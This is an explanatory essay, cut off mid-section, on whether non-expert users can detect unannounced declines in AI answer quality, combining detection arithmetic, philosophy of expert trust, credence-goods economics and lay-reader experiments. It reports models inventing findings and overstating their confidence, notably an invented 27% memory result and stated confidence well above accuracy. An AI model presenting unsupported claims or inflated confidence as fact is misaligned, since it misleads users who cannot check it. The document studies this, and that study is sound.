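# Can people notice when AI answers get worse in fields they do not know?

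## What a reader can and cannot tell from an answer

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used one within the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (*Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026).

People often ask AI models about medicines, contracts, tax and car engines because they do not know the answer. In many cases, someone who knew enough to judge the reply would not have needed to ask. Models make mistakes, and a company can change or replace its model at any time, which can make the answers better or worse.

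Whether people would notice is three separate questions. Can a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge tell that a particular answer is wrong? Can that reader tell that wrong answers have become more common? And would a whole population of users, including doctors, programmers and professional checkers, notice such a decline and get someone to correct it? The answers can differ. For example, a reader may catch an occasional glaring error without realizing that such errors have doubled. Even when no single user could show that answers have got worse, a large population may still detect the decline.

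### The terms

In April 2026 the academic Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. The summary also gave the publication year as 2019 instead of 2018. The 27% is a **hallucination**, a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Researchers often divide hallucinations into two kinds, as *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) explains. Some contradict the source, like the wrong year here, and others add material that the source does not support, like the memory finding. A reader could catch both errors by checking the paper, but not from the summary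 alone.

Illingworth caught the errors from having written the paper, and concedes that the summary alone would not have revealed them if the paper had been someone else's. From here on, **non-expert** means someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer to the question at hand. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the question and has little to do with education. The same academic is a non-expert when asking about worn brake pads, where a mechanic would be the expert.

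A **silent decline** is an unannounced drop in the quality of answers that does not show in their form. Suppose a household asks a chatbot about its tax return every spring. Last year one answer in twenty was wrong, and this year one in ten is, but the answers are just as long, neatly laid out and polite as before.

Economists call something a **credence good** if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is the standard example. A driver who pays for a new part can tell that the car runs, but never learns whether the old part would have lasted another five years. Many chatbot answers are also credence goods. A person who reads that a herbal supplement is harmless, takes it and feels fine has learned very little about whether the advice was right.

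**Outcome feedback** is a later result that shows a non-expert whether an answer was good. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students about their experience of hallucinations. One described code for an Arduino (a small programmable circuit board) that looked correct but did not work when tested. A person could learn this by running the code, without finding the fault in it.

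### How much of a decline one reader sees

Suppose a reader goes through many answers and flags the ones that seem wrong. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong. The reader's **hit rate**, *h*, is the share of wrong answers they flag, and their **false-alarm rate**, *f*, is the share of right answers they flag. **Discrimination** is how well the reader separates right answers from wrong ones, measured here by *h* − *f*. It is zero when the reader flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, as they would on average by tossing a coin.

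The flags come from two places. Wrong answers make up a share *e* of the total and the reader flags *h* of them; right answers make up the remaining 1 − *e* and the reader flags *f* of those. Adding the two gives the share of all answers that the reader flags, *F*:

$$F = he + f(1 - e) = f + (h - f)e$$

If *e* changes while *h* and *f* stay the same, *F* changes by (*h* − *f*) times as much. The decline therefore looks smaller to the reader than it is, and the worse the reader is at telling right answers from wrong ones, the smaller it looks.

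Take a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, figures chosen for easy arithmetic (experiments have measured real ones, and they vary a good deal by subject). Here is what happens in 100 answers when the number of errors doubles:

| | 10 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the reader flags | 4 | 8 |
| Right answers the reader flags | 9 | 8 |
| **All flags** | **13** | **16** |
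| Wrong answers the reader accepts | 6 | 12 |

Errors have doubled, but the reader sees only three more suspect answers in a hundred. Someone who asks twenty questions a month would go from suspecting 2.6 answers to suspecting 3.2, a change nobody would notice. The harmful errors are in the bottom row, and they have doubled too.

When *h*, the share of wrong answers a reader flags, equals *f*, the share of right answers they flag, the number of flags doesn't change at all as quality falls. A reader who flags a quarter of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones flags 25 in 100 whether ten answers are wrong or all of them are.

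Holding *h* and *f* fixed can overstate the reader's ability to notice a decline, because a decline can also change the kind of error. Suppose errors double from 10 to 20 in 100 and become subtler, so that the hit rate drops from 40% to 20%. The reader now flags four wrong answers and eight right ones. That total of twelve is one fewer than before the decline, so the model appears to this reader to have improved slightly.

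The false-alarm rate can also change when the answers do not. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, showed survey participants an example of a hallucination, and one wrote afterwards that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". In the example above, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 13% would produce the same three extra flags as a doubling of errors.

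**Calibration** is how closely a person's confidence in answers matches the share that are right. It is easily confused with discrimination, but a reader can have one without the other. A reader who has heard that a model is right nine times in ten, and so gives every answer 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If the model's accuracy then falls to eight in ten without the reader being told, the reader stays at 90% and is now overconfident, because nothing in the answers prompts a correction.

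### What can stand in for knowledge

A non-expert has to judge an answer by cues other than its subject matter. Under the formula, such a cue helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Fluency is a poor sign that an answer is right, because models write well whether or not they are right. For an experiment with 5,151 American users, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, wrote right and wrong versions of several chatbot answers. One pair concerned labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The right version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily and the wrong version 500 mg, but both had the same sentence structure and the same closing advice to consult a healthcare professional. Good form may even make readers less careful. Oliveira and colleagues had evaluators grade several models over three rounds. As the tasks became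 denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

There is some evidence from ordinary use that finished-looking work discourages scrutiny. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like a document or a working program, and in those conversations users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or question the model's reasoning (by 3.1 points). However, as Anthropic notes, people may have tested the program or shown the document to a colleague outside the chat, where the company could not see it.

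Stated confidence can affect how accurate readers think an answer is, even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Warren and colleagues attached labels of high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. On a five-point scale, readers' average rating of accuracy was about 0.15 points higher when the label showed high rather than low confidence, and it rose by almost exactly the same amount when the answer was right rather than wrong. Readers may also disagree about what such a label means. When the same team interviewed eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, and so saw no need to check it again.

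Internal contradiction is a better cue, because a reader can spot it without knowing the field. If an answer gives two different values for the same thing, at least one of them is wrong. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students saw a model contradict itself by switching from one pin number to another on a circuit. But a consistent answer can still be entirely false, like the labetalol dose.

A non-expert can look up a citation and discover that the paper does not exist. Nearly a quarter of the students' comments on hallucination problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources. But this check may be becoming less useful. Illingworth reports that invented references have almost stopped appearing, and that the usual fault is now a summary that claims more than its real source does, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. To catch that, a reader must open the source and understand it,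 which requires expertise.

Some people check an answer by asking the same question again. One student reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. This can expose some errors, since two incompatible answers cannot both be right, but it misses errors the model makes consistently. Challenging the answer is no more reliable. Students described some models that stuck to wrong answers and others that accepted wrong corrections.

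The strongest cue is what happens when the answer is used, if the reader can see it. When code crashes, a reader can tell that something is wrong without having to judge the code. But only some answers produce a visible result, and that result may test only part of the answer. For example, a program may run but return the wrong total.

### What users report

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, and most say they check the answers. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used a chatbot at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was were among the least common.

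In the same month, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked a representative American sample an open question about checking AI output (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Another 2025 survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. This is compatible with the 75% figure, because people who check only some of the time can count in both.

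The reason people check an answer matters more than how many say they check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd or clashed with what they already knew. The researchers point out that an error that is hard to detect raises no suspicion, so these users skip the check when they need it. Ryser and colleagues found something similar among 192 mostly German and Swiss respondents. Of those who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it by its poor content, and 5% credited intuition or common sense. Recognising poor content usually takes some familiarity with the subject.

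Users often say that they have trouble checking AI answers in fields they don't know. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025), most of the 25 people interviewed thought they could judge an answer's accuracy when they knew the topic, and others relied on outside checks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work. According to PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools*, 58 of them said that limited knowledge of the field made AI answers hard to verify. In a small multinational pilot, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), every participant felt able to solve the simple problems unaided, but only 86.4% felt able to verify the solution, and confidence in verifying fell as the problems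 became more complex.

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, but "somewhat" was the second-lowest of five options, and only 45% chose one of the top two. In the same survey, 81% said they had come across inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. This is limited evidence that they can judge accuracy, because their reports leave out every error they missed and include any right answers they mistook for errors. In terms of the formula, respondents report something like *F*, and *e* stays unknown. When asked about hallucinations, one of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

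The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has twice surveyed people who get news from chatbots. In August 2025, about half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and 29% were not sure whether they did (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). By August 2026 the first figure had reached 57% (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Chatbots may have become worse at news, but the figure would also rise if readers had become better at spotting errors or merely more suspicious. The group had also changed, because the share of adults who ever get news this way rose from 25% to 35% between the surveys. Many of these readers were also unsure of their own judgement. In the 2026 results, 29% found it easy to tell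 what was true, 36% found it difficult and 34% did not know (summarised in Plainspoke, 2026, *Tuesday, December 8, 2026*). Pew asked people what they thought of the news and did not check the news itself, so its figures cannot show whether the answers got worse or the readers changed.

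## Judging doctors, mechanics and other experts without their knowledge

People struggled to judge experts long before chatbots existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers have since worked out what evidence an outsider could use, and economists have studied what mechanics, dentists and taxi drivers do when their customers cannot check the work.

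### Why people trust without checking

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence himself, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He holds them because he has good reason to think that somebody else has the evidence. In his formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are about A, for example that A trained for years and has studied the question at length. B would have the same reasons even if A were wrong this time.

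Hardwig considers such trust rational because nobody has time to investigate everything, and someone who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. But a layperson who defers cannot check the expert. Good questions may expose an obvious quack, but a patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. Asking other physicians means relying on more experts. A layperson may also raise an objection that defeats the expert's view, but only experts can judge whether it does.

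Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on short-lived particles. The team measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. But experts can test each other's arguments, so they are likely to catch a colleague who is biased or dishonest, whereas a layperson who has only the expert's word has to worry about the expert's motives.

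In later work Hardwig called this trust "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that went too far. A novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than another. Goldman imagines a novice faced with two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence that might help the novice choose between them: their arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

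### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Novices cannot judge most of what experts base their arguments on. A juror who hears two engineers dispute why a bridge fell cannot tell whether the figures are right or support the conclusion. But the juror can notice if one engineer answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman takes as some sign that the first knows more. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give them without the knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even unanswered points help much, because an industry spokesman who has prepared for a debate will often outshine a scientist who has not. So hearing experts argue can help a novice spot someone who barely knows the subject, but it is a poor way to choose between two people who both sound competent.

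Counting experts seems safer. American courts relied on something like it for seventy years: from 1923 to 1993 the usual test for scientific testimony was whether its basis had won general acceptance in its field. The difficulty is that experts may be repeating each other. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the facts that a first and a second expert believe it. The two beliefs together favour *H* by this ratio:

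$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first expert believes *H* with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false. Learning that this expert believes *H* multiplies the odds of *H* by 4, so a novice who started at even odds should become 80% confident. If a second expert is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and the novice's confidence should rise to 94%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first does, their agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 80%, however many such followers there are. The same is true of a follower who copies the first expert only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not *H* is true.

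Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not always hold. It could fail, for example, when people choose carefully whom to follow, because the size of an expert's following is then some evidence about that expert. But to know whether they chose carefully, a novice has to know how opinions form in the field, which Levy points out is itself specialist knowledge. Scientists rightly defer to one another all the time, and how much deference is healthy varies by discipline. When climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, a novice cannot refute them just by counting the scientists who agree.

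Credentials are easier to look up. A degree or licence means that established members of a profession once judged the holder competent. Goldman therefore treats it as another form of agreement among experts, with the same weakness that it is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found the real expertise of mental health professionals very doubtful despite their many qualifications. Credentials also don't show which side to trust in a long-running dispute, because both sides usually have them. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who sided with the climate sceptics. A licence is still useful to someone choosing a dentist, because it rules out most people who have never studied dentistry.

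Novices can often discover an expert's interests without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 paper in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid for a study has some reason to discount a favourable result. But that reader still cannot tell which favourable studies are wrong, and part of the gap could arise if companies mostly fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Knowing about interests helps least when both sides have them, or when a whole field shares the same bias, because then the experts a novice might ask for a second opinion share it too.

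Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them because some answers become easy to check later, even if they could not judge them when they were given. Hardly anyone in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. A car owner who doesn't know why the engine stalls can still see whether it runs after the repair. Repeated successes like these are unlikely to be luck, because a mechanic or doctor usually has to pick the right answer from a great many. Once a few experts have proved themselves, a novice can also place some trust in the people they train and recommend.

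Most outcomes are weaker evidence of an expert's skill than they seem. Levy distinguishes car repair from maintenance. With maintenance, the driver cannot tell whether a part such as a brake pad needed replacing. Comparing experiences with friends does not answer the question, because they may drive differently or on different roads. Sometimes even experts disagree about what happened. Levy describes research linking the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession.

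A track record is also the only one of the five that reliably changes when an expert gets worse. A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake has the same diploma and financial interests as before, and may argue just as well. But the record has to be recent. If a mechanic gets 200 repairs right in a row and then botches three of the next ten, the overall success rate is still 98.6%, while the rate over the last ten is 70%.

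Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence, often sensibly. He objects that the evidence mostly extends trust they already have to new people. A professorship, for example, impresses only people who already trust universities. He adds that a dispute tends to end when novices can easily read the experts' track records, so the disputes that last are the ones in which they cannot. The argument is strong for climate or pandemic policy but weaker for choosing a plumber, where nobody is working hard to confuse the customer.

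Goldman and Levy both start from cases where experts disagree, so a novice can tell that at least one of them is wrong. A patient who trusts a single doctor doesn't get that warning if the doctor slowly gets worse.

### Fields that outsiders cannot test

If track records are the best evidence, novices are worst off in fields where they can never see a result. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls these fields subtle, because only experts can tell good work from bad. He can't tell by looking whether something is a good proof in number theory or mechanically generated garbage. In the fields he calls obvious, there are tests that an ordinary adult can read. Anyone can see whether a champion axe-thrower hits the target, and passengers know that planes rarely crash, even though few of them understand aeronautical engineering.

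Outsiders may be able to judge experts in a subtle field through its links to an obvious one. Nguyen trusts particle physicists because nuclear engineers rely on them, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. A **cognitive island** is a field that has no test outsiders can understand and no link to a field that has one. In such a field, only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen suggests morality and art as likely examples.

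The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless because novices cannot identify them and other experts do not need them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between novice and expert. In one of his examples, an academic adviser keeps raising arguments that his student had missed and, on reflection, finds better than her own. This gives her good grounds for thinking that he knows more than she does, even though no outside test exists.

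However, this only works if the student's own judgement is reasonably good. People with bad moral judgement will be impressed by bad arguments and choose advisers who make their views worse, a trap that Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People can fall into it without being lazy or dishonest. If an adviser gets worse by gradually adopting the client's own mistakes, the client will think that the adviser is improving.

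The best reply to Nguyen is that few fields in which people seek practical advice are completely cut off from outside checks. Medicine, law, engineering and tax all produce some results that outsiders can see, such as a recovery, a lost case or a fine. Nguyen allows for this, and says that isolation comes in degrees. He calls a nearly isolated field a "cognitive swamp", and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example, since outsiders could hardly check it until it failed.

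But a visible result supports only the part of a field that produced it. A working reactor is good evidence for the physics that engineers used to build it, but little evidence for a theory of the early universe that they never needed. Similarly, a patient may see that a doctor's treatment for a rash works but never find out whether the doctor's advice on preventing heart disease is any good. So even when outsiders can test a profession as a whole, its clients may be unable to test a great deal of its advice.

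### What experts do when customers cannot check

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Sutter (2023) lists three ways to cheat for an expert who both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Overtreatment means providing more than the customer needs, undertreatment means providing too little, and overcharging means billing for more than the expert provided. Undertreatment is the easiest for customers to notice. If a mechanic does too little, the car still stalls, so the customer can often tell that something is wrong. After overtreatment the car runs perfectly, so the customer has no such sign. Overcharging doesn't affect how the car runs, and only someone who can see what the mechanic did will catch it.

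Two rules can help. **Liability** requires the expert to solve the customer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. **Verifiability** lets the customer see which treatment the expert provided, which rules out overcharging. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) showed that, in theory, either rule is enough to make experts behave honestly under certain conditions, including that customers are alike and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis.

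A small example shows how verifiability could do this. Suppose a car needs either a minor repair, which costs the mechanic €50, or a major one, which costs €150. If the mechanic charges €90 and €250, the profit is €40 on the minor repair and €100 on the major one, so the mechanic gains by recommending a major repair to everyone. If the prices are €90 and €190, the profit is €40 either way and the mechanic has no reason to lie. Customers who understand this will prefer a mechanic who earns the same on both repairs, and competition or the wish to attract customers then pushes mechanics toward such prices.

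A mechanic who is liable for the repair has to leave the car working. If customers cannot see which repair they got, the mechanic can still charge everyone for the major one. Customers come to expect this, so there is in effect a single price. Since the mechanic collects that price regardless, the most profitable choice is the cheapest repair that fixes the car, which is also the right one. If customers cannot see the repair and the mechanic is not liable, the mechanic can do the minor repair, charge for the major one and leave some cars broken. Customers who foresee this may stop coming.

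People do not behave quite as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, found that liability made the market work much better, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting sellers build up a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not lead sellers to provide the right treatment more often. One likely reason verifiability did so little is that customers who can see which treatment they received still have to work out the seller's incentives from the prices to infer whether it was the right one.

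Field experiments show how much sellers exploit customers who know less than they do. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some posed as locals, and others as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Passengers who seemed not to know how fares worked were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Passengers' apparent wealth made no difference. The researchers could measure the detours because they knew the correct route, which an ordinary visitor would not.

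For *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers with a deliberately damaged memory module to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when the customer said nothing about insurance. It was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for more hours than they had worked. In both cases, a customer would have left with a working computer and no sign of being overcharged.

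In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than one in four recommended treatment anyway, and dentists with open appointments were more likely to do so. Appearing better informed did not significantly reduce these recommendations, although it had helped the taxi passengers. It may be harder to convince a dentist that one understands teeth than to convince a driver that one knows the route.

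All three experiments needed someone who already knew the right answer, whether that was the shortest route, the broken part or the healthy tooth. A single customer has nothing to compare the service with. The economists could measure the fraud because they sent the same known problem to many sellers and tallied their responses.

These experiments are mostly about experts who know the right answer and profit by hiding it. Equal profit margins don't help when an honest expert is getting worse. Liability still does, because the expert pays for a failed repair whatever caused it, but it too depends on the customer noticing the failure.

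### From a field one knows to fields one does not

Most people are experts in something, and it is natural to judge a source by how well it covers that subject. An accountant who finds that a newspaper always gets tax right may decide to trust its medical coverage too. The novelist Michael Crichton complained in a 2002 speech, *Why Speculate?*, that readers who see that an article on their own subject is hopelessly wrong still turn the page and believe what the same newspaper says about the Middle East. He called this "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

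Both inferences depend on whether accuracy in one field predicts accuracy in another. Suppose half of newspapers are careful and get 5% of their articles wrong in every field, while the other half are careless and get 40% wrong. At first, a reader should expect 22.5% of a newspaper's articles on an unfamiliar subject to be wrong. If the reader then checks one article in a familiar field and finds it wrong, the newspaper is eight times as likely to be careless as careful, and the expected error rate elsewhere rises to 36%. If the article is right, the expected rate falls only to about 19%, since even careless newspapers get most articles right. In this example, one error should therefore change the reader's estimate more than one correct article. If accuracy in the two fields were unrelated, the estimate should stay at 22.5% in both cases.

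A human expert's skill in one field is often weak evidence of skill in another. Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, argues that experts often cannot transfer their skill even to fields that seem similar. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, describes research in which experts generally outperform novices at chess, weather forecasting and judging livestock, but not at clinical psychiatry, long-term political forecasting or financial advice. The usual explanation is that experts in the first group get direct feedback and learn from it. A source may therefore be good at subjects where mistakes show quickly but poor at subjects where they are slow to show. This makes it especially risky to judge a source by its answers in a familiar field when the unfamiliar subject is one where mistakes are slow to show,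 which is also where people most need a way to judge it.

Readers who notice more errors in a newspaper's coverage of a subject they know can infer that its other coverage has also got worse if the errors have a shared cause. A physicist who sees more mistakes in the science pages is right to worry about the foreign news if the editors have sacked the fact-checkers, but the foreign news is probably no worse if the only physics correspondent has retired. Physics may also be unusually hard to report on, and a newspaper that gets quantum mechanics wrong can still be trusted with the football scores. It is therefore sometimes reasonable for readers to notice errors in one section and still trust the others.

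Accurate articles in a familiar field justify trusting articles in an unfamiliar one only if accuracy in both has a shared cause, the familiar field is at least as hard, and the reader has checked enough articles to notice a moderate error rate. A physicist who has read three accurate articles about physics has learned very little about how physics compares in difficulty with other fields or whether the error rate is moderate.

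### Applying the five kinds of evidence to a language model

Language models weaken most of these signs. A model can argue fluently for either side of a question and answer objections at once, so doing well in a debate is little evidence that it is right. Other models may agree because they learned from much the same text, which makes them more like Goldman's followers than independent experts, and the same worry applies to AI judges. Test scores are the closest thing to credentials, but they apply to a particular version, which a company can replace without the user noticing. The company's commercial interests are easy to guess, but they do not show which answers are wrong. The remaining sign, the track record, is useful wherever the user sees what happens next. Levy remarks that he has little hope of understanding how a language model works but can easily tell when ChatGPT breaks down,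 because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But a model that gives the wrong drug dose slightly more often than it did last month still produces sensible-looking answers, and a user can build up a record of its mistakes only by finding out the right dose in each case.

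## Lay readers given wrong answers: quiz and medical experiments

Researchers have tested readers of AI answers much as the economists tested repair shops. They collect answers they know to be right or wrong, show them to people who mostly don't know the subject, and count how many right answers and how many wrong ones the readers doubt.

### Judging quiz answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a model's answer to a quiz question was correct. Some judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, on subjects ranging from high-school physics to professional exams. Others judged trivia answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each person saw 40 questions and could use only the model's explanation and their own knowledge.

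Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence with the model's. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, it might give 46% to option C and less to each of the others, and the researchers took that 46% as the model's confidence in C. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities, and someone who reads only a fluent explanation for C may be 95% sure of it.

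The **calibration gap** is the amount by which people's confidence is worse calibrated than the model's. To measure it, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and worked out how far the average confidence in each band was from the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

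Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number in band *m*, and conf and acc are, respectively, the average confidence and the share of right answers in that band. If readers are 90% confident in a band of answers and 60% of them are right, that band is off by 30 points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models' in all three experiments, and people's error for GPT-3.5 was about 29 points. On the multiple-choice questions, their error was large mainly because they were too confident.

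Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly from low to high model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated them.

But even readers who expected too much of the model could have been more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The **discrimination gap** is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The people's score corresponds to a hit rate (*h*) roughly 13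 to 20 points above the false-alarm rate (*f*), depending on how the ratings are distributed. If a model's errors rose from 10% to 20%, such readers would flag at most two more answers in a hundred.

Most participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. When they differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

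Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length. The average AUC was 0.54 for people who read the long explanations and 0.57 for those who saw no reasons, too small a difference to show that either group did better.

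The same experiments also varied the wording, beginning answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of the model's actual confidence. People became much less confident when the wording expressed doubt. To simulate a model that reports its confidence accurately, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. People's own answers became no more accurate, however. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still does not know the right one, although in ordinary life they could ask somebody else.

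Wording that honestly reflects a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews several methods of measuring a model's confidence and puts the usual AUC on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, about the same as for the older models. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time could cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but this would also withhold 52% of its correct ones.

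Models also tend to overstate their confidence when asked to give it as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 88%, while accuracy was 79%. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on a test called MMMU-Pro, but its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10 points. For the worst model, the difference was almost 60 points.

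*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models' stated confidence fell less than their accuracy as questions became harder. If the same thing happens when a model gets worse, the decline could be hard to notice, because its answers will sound only slightly less certain while many more of them are wrong. This is a guess, because the experiment changed only the questions, not the models.

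### Judging medical answers

Medicine is a natural place to test lay readers because many people already use chatbots for health information. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had done so in the past year.

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They used 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 doctors' answers in three experiments, each with about 100 people.

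In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The low-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.85 for the doctors' answers and 4.26 for the high-accuracy AI answers. Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 95% of the high-accuracy ones to be valid, which gives a hit rate of 13%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and discrimination of only 0.08. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

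There are three reasons not to be too alarmed by these figures. First, "low accuracy" often meant something milder than wrong. An answer went into that group even if the physicians gave it three maybes and one yes, so a lay reader who called it valid was making only a small mistake.

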